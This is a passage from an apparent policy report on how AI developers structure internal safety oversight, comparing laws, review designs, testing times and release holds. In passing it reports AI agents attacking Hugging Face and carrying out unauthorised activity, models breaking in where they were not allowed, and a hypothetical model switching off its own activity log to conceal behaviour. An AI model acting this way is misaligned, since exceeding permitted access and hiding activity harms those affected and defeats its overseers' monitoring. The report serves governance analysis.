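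This is a reasonable explanation for having two documents, and Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. But OpenAI's newer framework, the one it risks a fine in California for breaking, contains little about who makes the decision. Those details are in the older framework, which OpenAI can change more freely. A court might treat the details as binding because the newer framework refers to them, but relying on that would be risky until a court has decided.

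Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that even the older framework doesn't ensure any particular protective practice. Under that framework, the chief executive can still accept whatever risk remains.

Voluntary commitments can still influence what a company does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release, and reports that its largest planned run was still on hold. The Hugging Face incident was another reason for the slowdown, but staff who wanted to slow down could cite a company document that set the threshold.

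### What the laws require

The table shows how far each law or proposal would stop a company from removing its safety function. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware go further on releases than any of these because they protect a board committee that can halt a release, but the agreements apply only to OpenAI.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Independent safety function inside the company | Largest fine |
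|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Expected, with some flexibility | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only a description of the company's governance | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Only a description of the company's governance | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
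| Amodei's plan for a federal law | Proposal | Neither, but outside evaluators would work in each company | Not settled |

### The EU Code of Practice

The Code's safety chapter, which applies to the most capable general-purpose models, comes closest to requiring the structure that banks use. It divides responsibility for severe risks into four roles. A board committee or another suitable independent body is responsible for oversight. The other three follow the three lines model. Research and product executives own the risks, another executive such as a chief risk officer provides support and monitoring, and someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance.

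The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. Jared Kaplan's two jobs at Anthropic may therefore conflict with the Code, as they would with the Basel guidelines. A company that follows this division can presume it has met the Code's requirement. It may choose another arrangement, but must then show that it is suitable. The Code also expects companies to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

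OpenAI's public framework gives the oversight role to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. The framework doesn't name the people in the other three roles, although a fuller version for the European authorities may. A parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, so this board may be independent of the research managers but not of OpenAI's leadership.

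The Code does much more to ensure that a safety function exists than to ensure that it has power. It tells companies not to release a model if its risks are unacceptable, but leaves that judgment to the company. It doesn't give the risk officer or the auditor a veto, or specify who can dismiss them.

Companies don't have to sign the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that refuses must still comply with the AI Act and show the European Commission by other means that it does. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. A fine of 3% of turnover is large enough to worry a chief executive, but the Commission would first have to prove a breach, which is difficult when a duty depends on what is "appropriate" for the company.

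An organisation chart can also satisfy a regulator without changing how anyone works. METR (2025) published a model framework based mainly on the Code, with sample wording that any developer may copy. This saves a small company a lot of drafting, but it also makes a well-written document easy to produce, so regulators should ask to meet the risk officer and see some decisions that changed after a challenge.

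### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Its main duties apply to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53 creating new requirements for developers* lists what the framework must describe, including the company's internal governance practices, its use of outside assessors, and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use. A developer could meet the governance requirement by naming its head of research as the person responsible, without having a risk officer, an auditor or a board committee.

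The law makes companies keep promises that they write themselves, which gives them a reason to promise less. A company that commits to having its safety chief sign every release breaks the law if it skips one signature, while a promise that leaders will "consider safety input as appropriate" is hard to break. A legal minimum would remove much of the advantage of promising less, because every large developer would have to promise at least that minimum.

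A dispute in early 2026 showed how hard it can be to prove a violation. Not For Private Gain notes claims that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had skipped the misalignment safeguards that its framework required for models at the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A clearer framework would have made it easier to tell who was right.

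SB 53 also lets a company remove its safety function openly. For example, a developer that deleted the post of safety chief from its framework on 1 March would meet the law's requirement for changes if it published the new version and its reasons by 31 March. Employees, journalists and customers could then object, but California couldn't order the company to restore the post. A $1 million fine for ignoring the framework would also be small for a developer that spends billions on computing power.

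Earlier proposals in California went further and included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Audits would have let the state check whether a company's safety staff do what its framework describes. Without them, the state depends heavily on the company's own reports and on employees who come forward.

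### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The original bill would still have let companies decide how to structure their safety function, but a safety chief could have warned the chief executive that a launch might be illegal.

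The amended law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal governance, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and has long asked companies who is responsible for a risk and whom that person reports to. If the new office asks AI developers the same questions, it may achieve more than the law's text suggests.

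### Protection for whistleblowers

A safety employee who fears dismissal may keep quiet, even in a company with well-designed reporting lines. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe this, even if they turn out to be wrong.

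Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. SB 53 therefore requires a route from safety staff to the board, even though it doesn't require a safety department. Quarterly reports would often be too slow to affect a launch, so an employee with an urgent warning may need to contact the authorities directly.

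If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protects individual employees but not the team they work in. A company could close its safety department six months after a complaint, call it a reorganisation and offer everyone another job at the same pay. Each employee would then have difficulty showing retaliation.

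The protection also leaves out many people who might notice a problem. A product engineer who isn't responsible for safety risks would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct but gives less help when a dangerous decision is legal. The New York act has no whistleblower protection of its own. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act.

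### A federal law

Amodei has asked Congress for more than disclosure. Anthropic's earlier Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework relied mainly on disclosure and gave companies 30 days to correct a violation. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that policy was moving far too slowly for the technology. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

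The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) would also make developers use outside evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, at least one evaluator must have no financial ties to the developer, and a system would rate and assign evaluators so that companies can't choose the most lenient. The framework would let the government block risky models. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law the same month. Under that blueprint, which Khan (2026) examines provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluator could not block a release.

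In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added proposals to place evaluators inside the leading companies and to let government block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Safety staff would then have time to study a model before it affected its successor, without first having to persuade the chief executive to wait.

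David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Capture happens when an industry shapes rules to suit itself, for example by making them too expensive for smaller competitors to follow. The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic has been circulating its own bill in Congress. Congress could reduce the danger by exempting small developers and having someone other than the leading companies write the tests. The risk of capture is a much weaker argument against having any rules, because the largest developers would also benefit from having none.

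Safety advocates had the opposite complaint about Anthropic's bill, which Politico published in October. They thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The company might release the model before the government could gather that evidence.

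The bill would also have overridden some state laws. In June, Anthropic had argued that Congress should do this only if the federal rules were at least as strict. It conceded that the leaked wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The wording matters for safety staff because a broad override could remove California's whistleblower protection without replacing it.

Amodei's plan would subject developers to an outside check, but a developer could still close its own safety department, leaving the outside evaluators with fewer people to question and fewer internal tests to examine. Congress could make such a closure harder by requiring each leading developer to have a safety chief with the same two reporting lines as a large bank's risk officer and the protection from dismissal that the Basel Committee recommends.

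## Independence and speed compared

Current laws leave most of these choices to the developer. A company that wants independent safety staff therefore has to decide how much delay it will accept. Some kinds of independence add long delays, while others add almost none.

### The designs side by side

The table describes each design in its best-documented form. "Time to act" means the time people need to give their decision or advice after hearing a warning.

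| Design | Who can dismiss them | Who pays | What they see, and when | Time to act | Can they hold a release? | Who can override them | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory group inside management | Executives | The company, from budgets executives control | Test results, as staff report them | Hours or days | No | The chief executive | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns, but it is unclear who decided |
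| Safety chief under the chief executive | Usually the chief executive | The company | Plans and test results, from early on | Hours | Only if the rules require their approval | The chief executive, unless the rules prevent it | No well-documented case of a safety chief stopping a release alone |
| Risk chief who also reports to the board | The directors, under the Basel guidelines | The company, with a budget the directors approve | Risks across the company, from early on | Hours to warn, days for directors to respond | No | The chief executive or the directors | MF Global's directors heard the warning and rejected it |
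| Technical authority | The head of the organisation | A central budget outside the project | Requirements and waiver requests, from the design stage | Almost none, because the project waits for approval | Yes | The head of the organisation | NASA officials appealed against a 2006 shuttle launch and lost |
| Board committee | The board | The company | Briefings, mostly close to the release | Days | Yes | Nobody in management | OpenAI's committee formally requested two delays |
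| Separate board or trust | Usually its own members | Its own assets or money from the company | What directors and executives pass on | Weeks, if it has to replace directors | Rarely | Nobody directly, but staff and investors can resist | OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned five days later |
| Internal auditors | The board or its audit committee | The company, with a budget the directors approve | Records from the whole company, usually after a decision | Weeks or months | No | Management can reject their advice | Little public evidence from AI developers |
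| Embedded assessors | Their own employer, though the developer can end the arrangement | Their own organisation or the developer | Training, tests and monitoring, within agreed limits | Weeks or months | No | Management can ignore their findings | METR's requests led Anthropic to discover a fourth break-in by its models |

The staff who see test results first can usually only advise. OpenAI's board committee can halt a release, but it depends on briefings that arrive late in the process. A technical authority comes closest to combining early information with the power to make binding decisions. However, its track record is in spacecraft and submarine programmes, and the head of the organisation can still overrule it.

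The table leaves out the delay that each design adds to safe releases, because this depends mostly on how often people use their powers. An advisory group that demands a new laboratory study for every update will slow a company down more than a board committee that steps in twice in twenty months.

### A warning five days before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model on a Monday. On the Wednesday before, an evaluator notices that the model switched off its own activity log in 3 of 40 test runs. The research lead blames a bug in the test software, while the evaluator suspects that the model was concealing something. Engineers need eight days to find out, so somebody has to hold the release or accept the risk.

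If an advisory group inside management recommended a delay on Thursday, the chief executive would answer quickly, probably by Friday. But the group could not block the release, so the model would still ship on Monday if the chief executive found the research lead's explanation convincing.

A safety chief could phone the chief executive on Wednesday evening. If the company needs the safety chief's signature to release a model, the release is delayed until the safety chief signs. Otherwise, the outcome again depends on the chief executive.

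A risk chief with a second reporting line would also phone the chair of the board's risk committee. The committee next meets in a month, and the chair may not be able to gather the directors by Monday. The call is still useful because the chief executive must decide knowing that a director has heard the warning.

A technical authority might already require a complete activity log for every test run. The model has failed that requirement, so the research lead needs a waiver, and the authority can refuse it until the investigation ends. Nobody has to arrange a meeting or persuade an executive. If the authority had not already required logs, it would have a much weaker reason to refuse.

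A board committee can order a hold if it hears about the problem in time. Suppose executives briefed the committee on Tuesday, the day before the missing logs were discovered. If the committee has its own staff and the evaluator can contact them, the staff could read the test records on Thursday and the directors could vote by phone on Friday. If the evaluator can reach the committee only through executives, the directors may not learn about the missing logs until after the launch.

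Trustees couldn't replace the company's directors by Monday, though a trustee could phone a director and ask questions. Internal auditors probably wouldn't hear about the dispute that week, but months later they might discover that nobody had answered the evaluator in writing. An embedded assessor might have noticed missing logs in an earlier version of the model and could warn the executives and directors at once, but couldn't stop the launch.

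The company would do best with a combination in which the safety chief orders a short hold on Wednesday and the board committee confirms it on Friday. Engineers start investigating on Wednesday evening and finish on Thursday of the following week. If they find a harmless bug, the company launches three days late, compared with eight days late if everyone had argued until Monday before starting the investigation. An early temporary hold can therefore save time even when the warning turns out to be wrong.

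### What a second approval adds

A company can also ask more people to approve each release. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), published in the American Economic Review in 1986, studies how this affects an organisation's mistakes. It assumes that everyone who judges a project sometimes rejects a good one or accepts a bad one, and compares an organisation where two people must both approve a project with one where either can approve it alone.

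Some invented numbers illustrate the result. Suppose a reviewer passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones.

| Who must approve | Safe models released | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 95% | 20% |
| Two independent reviewers, both of whom must approve | 90.25% | 4% |
| Two reviewers who must both approve, but the second copies the first half the time | 92.6% | 12% |
| Two independent reviewers, either of whom can approve | 99.75% | 36% |

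If two independent reviewers each pass 20% of unsafe models and 95% of safe ones, both will pass an unsafe model 4% of the time and a safe one 90.25% of the time. Requiring the second approval removes four-fifths of the unsafe releases, but it nearly doubles the share of safe models that the company holds by mistake, from 5% to 9.75%.

Whether requiring an extra approval is worthwhile depends on how many models are unsafe and how much harm they do. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 models are unsafe, and one reviewer lets 10 of them through. A second reviewer stops 8 of those 10 but wrongly holds about 45 more safe models, or roughly six for each unsafe model stopped. A third reviewer would stop one or two more unsafe models and wrongly hold another 43 safe ones, or about 27 for each unsafe model stopped, so adding a third is much less worthwhile than adding a second.

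Sah and Stiglitz treat a rejected project as lost, whereas an AI company can usually release a safe model a little later. A second approval is therefore worth having if one unsafe release would do more harm than delaying six safe models. A model that might help someone attack hospitals easily meets that test, but one whose only risk is poor writing does not. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) later worked out, in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, how many reviewers an organisation should have, given the cost of each review.

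The calculation also assumes that reviewers don't change their behaviour when a colleague joins them. In the 1985 paper, two people who must both approve a project each set a looser standard than people who can approve one alone, because the first knows that someone will check again and the second knows that someone already has. This is sensible in the economists' model, but it makes the second approval less valuable than it looks. If each of our two reviewers relaxed enough to pass 97% of safe models and 35% of unsafe ones, together they would pass about 94% and 12%, and the company would lose about half of the protection it expected.

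### Shared information and shared managers

Two diligent, honest reviewers can still make the same mistake. If the second reads the first one's conclusion before starting, they may simply agree with it. If this happens half the time, the pair passes 12% of unsafe models instead of 4%. One reviewer alone would pass 20%, so the company gets only half the expected reduction. Both reviewers may also miss a danger because they rely on the same test and it can't detect that danger.

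A shared manager can do more damage. Suppose both reviewers report to a research lead who, in one case out of four, wants a launch and gets both of them to approve it. They then pass all the unsafe models in that quarter of cases and 4% of the rest, which is 28% overall. A single reviewer with an independent manager would pass only 20%. In this example, the company gains more by moving one reviewer to a different manager than by hiring a second reviewer for the same one.

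Adding reviewers does little to reduce bias if they all think alike. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives a formula for how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to when its members share biases: n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Here n is the number of people on the panel and r is the correlation between their biases, which runs from 0 when the biases are unrelated to 1 when everyone leans the same way. Twelve people with a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias about as well as 1.1 independent people, and even with a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to fewer than two.

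The random part of their errors still averages out, so the twelve agree closely on an answer that may be wrong. An AI company could easily create such a panel by hiring all its evaluators from the same research group. Arbuzov hasn't estimated these correlations from any real panel, so the formula is better as a warning than as a way to decide how many reviewers to hire.

A company can detect a bias its reviewers share by testing them on cases with known answers, but not by checking whether they agree. For example, it could give them ten test models, four of which contain a fault that engineers planted. If two reviewers miss the same three faulty models, they need different training or different tests. If they each miss a different one, each can catch the fault the other missed.

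Arbuzov also simulated hiring by three interviewers. Averaging their scores led to slightly better hires than giving each interviewer a veto, because one unlucky low score could no longer rule out a good candidate. Vetoes saved time because the interviews stopped at the first refusal. An AI company should be careful about using averaging, because if a biologist finds that a model can design a toxin, the danger remains even when two security specialists are satisfied.

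### Reviews at the same time

Two reviewers can work at the same time. If each needs ten days, the company waits ten days instead of the twenty it would wait if they worked in sequence. As long as both must approve and they work independently, this doesn't lead to more mistakes. It may lead to fewer, because neither can copy a conclusion that the other hasn't reached yet.

Starting both reviews together wastes some work, because the second reviewer sometimes examines a model that the first is about to reject. With the invented numbers above, this happens to about 88 of 1,000 models. A company would normally rather waste those reviews than add ten days to all the others.

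Reviews have to run one after the other when the second depends on the first, as when one team checks whether another's repair worked. Computing power can also be a limit. If two teams run their reviews at the same time on the same chips, each review will take longer.

### How long testing takes

Public evidence on testing time is patchy, and most of it concerns OpenAI. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that the company had tested GPT-4o in about a week to meet a launch date that May. According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the Financial Times reported the following April that the time given to testers had fallen from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one of them called this reckless.

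Software can now run in an afternoon many tests that people once carried out by hand, so shorter testing isn't always worse. OpenAI's framework from the same month relied on automated tests first. But experts still need time to try out a model, understand a strange answer and think of a test nobody planned. If the company cut all kinds of testing from months to days, it probably lost some of that work.

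There seems to be no comparable public figure for OpenAI's newest models, but the dates for Astra give a rough idea. OpenAI published Astra's system card 27 days after determining that the model might have reached the Critical threshold. Staff had started testing earlier, so the 27 days don't cover the whole review, but the company still had little time between recognising an unusually serious risk and publishing its case for release.

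An outside review can take as long as the gap between model releases, or longer, so customers may be using a newer model by the time it finishes. Gomez and colleagues cited an estimate of about 110 days between major models, and OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, only a month or two after GPT-6 Astra. Transluce's pilot took six weeks, and Apollo Research's took four months.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outsiders assess a company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A quarterly report would come too late for many launches, but outsiders can use these slower assessments to check whether the company's tests and monitors work well. The company's evaluators can then run those tests on each new model within days.

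### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two figures for every new generation of models. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review specified in advance. The team would report what the model can do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

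Suppose a company takes 90 days to build a model and 60 days to check it. A year later, it builds a model every 45 days but still needs 60 days to check each one. If one team does all the checking, it falls another 15 days behind with each model. After four models, it is 60 days behind, or one whole review. The paper uses the term "review debt" for problems that a company carries into the next model because nobody has finished assessing them in the last one.

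A company can't tell from the two figures when it should stop. Checking can safely take longer than building if there are enough teams, and a model that took a year to build may still get a careless review. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore combine the figures with the commitment to finish certain reviews before the next major step.

A company could make its figures look better without improving anything, either by choosing a narrow review that its staff can finish quickly or by declaring the review complete while important questions remain open. The start of training is also hard to define. OpenAI planned to build several versions of GPT-6 on one base model, so the time to build a later version could be a few weeks or many months, depending on whether training the base model counts.

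The paper proposes that an independent supervisor measure both times, record each stage separately and publish any change in the counting rules. Until such a supervisor exists, the company would take the measurements itself and publish its definitions. Even honestly reported figures could do harm if executives treated a short checking time as a target, because the easiest way to meet it is to check less carefully.

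Rosenbacke and colleagues think companies should also record delays like the two months OpenAI took to understand its agents' unauthorised activity. As a third figure, a company could publish its typical time from a serious warning to a decision, along with its slowest case of the year. The slowest case matters because a company could answer 49 of 50 warnings within a day, forget the other one, and still report a short typical time.

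### Ways to get a faster answer

The simplest way to shorten the final review is to do more of it earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal rather than something it can already produce. If evaluators start such a document during training, they can spend launch week checking what has changed. In the five-day example, someone might have noticed the missing logs a month earlier.

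A company can also agree in advance on what each result will lead to. Suppose it agrees that any unexplained gap in an activity log delays a release. Staff then don't have to spend two days arguing about whether three gaps in 40 runs are serious, and the engineers can start looking for the cause. Such rules will sometimes delay a release over a harmless bug, so the company needs a quick way to clear those cases.

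OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing internal runs applies the same idea. The company also aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If both steps work, someone acts within about an hour, compared with the 22 days OpenAI took after its June alert. This requires no new board or reporting line. But the targets don't show how often staff meet them, and the process won't start if the monitors miss the danger.

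A safety chief could also order an emergency hold, which would expire unless two directors voted to confirm it within 72 hours. The safety chief would need new evidence to order a second hold over the same problem. Directors would have to be available at weekends, which is a modest demand if the company rarely uses the procedure.

Someone more junior can approve minor releases. A company with twenty releases a year and a ten-day review for each spends 200 days on review. If 16 of the releases are small updates that one evaluator can approve in a day each, the total falls to 56 days. The safety function should decide which releases count as minor, and give a few of them, chosen at random, a full review. Two such reviews would bring the total to 74 days.

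OpenAI already allows lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. It can also decide not to update its report on an existing model if it plans to release a more capable one in less than a month. This exemption could become a problem as releases speed up, because if new models arrive every month, OpenAI could keep using it while customers continue to rely on the older model.

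### Whether delay only helps competitors

Critics of internal holds argue that a careful company only hurts itself. Its competitors keep working while it waits, then win its customers and attract its researchers. If those competitors are less careful, the most advanced models end up with the people least likely to use them responsibly. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it weakened its promise to pause, and OpenAI has argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind.

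The effect of safety holds on competition depends on how long the delay is compared with the time between releases. Suppose a company releases a major model every 110 days and holds one in five of them for two weeks. The average delay is 2.8 days per model, or about 2.5% of the time between releases, which gives a competitor very little advantage. If the company releases a model every 30 days, the same holds average about 9% of the interval. The objection is therefore stronger when releases are more frequent.

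Holding a release also doesn't have to stop research, because the company's researchers can keep learning from a model that customers can't use. The company then loses less by waiting, but a hold that allows internal use doesn't protect against the dangers of that use. If the company has to stop internal work as well, competitors gain more.

Skipping a check can delay work more than carrying it out. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It restored some of this work fairly quickly, but in mid-August, about a month after discovering the attack, it still had many tasks on hold and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of the slowdown came from Astra's new abilities rather than the attack, but better monitoring in May would probably have delayed OpenAI less.

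Customers might also reward a careful company. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that hospitals and banks can use AI faster when they can explain who checked it and who could have stopped it. Safety would then be a commercial advantage, but only if buyers ask those questions and reject poor answers. The paper doesn't show that they do, and many customers may choose the cheaper or more capable model instead.

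None of this fully answers the objection to a long pause. That would require several companies to slow down together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with OpenAI's competitors, although agreement could be difficult. OpenAI has since promised to work with other developers on shared standards and to support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Its latest proposal leaves open the exact threshold and how a company would show that it is safe to continue (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

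Companies could start by each signing a commitment that takes effect only when enough others have signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with a treaty that binds nobody until a certain number of countries have ratified it. No company would have to go first, but a single important competitor could make the others reluctant to sign by staying out. The companies would also need a way to check on each other. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites, even though neither trusted the other.

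Until there is such an agreement, executives will sometimes have good reason to worry about competitors. But they can also cite competition to excuse almost any launch, and they benefit personally when others accept the argument. A company could require them to put the argument in writing, name the competitor and estimate how far a specific delay would set the company back. Non-executive directors could then decide whether a two-week hold would change who leads the industry.
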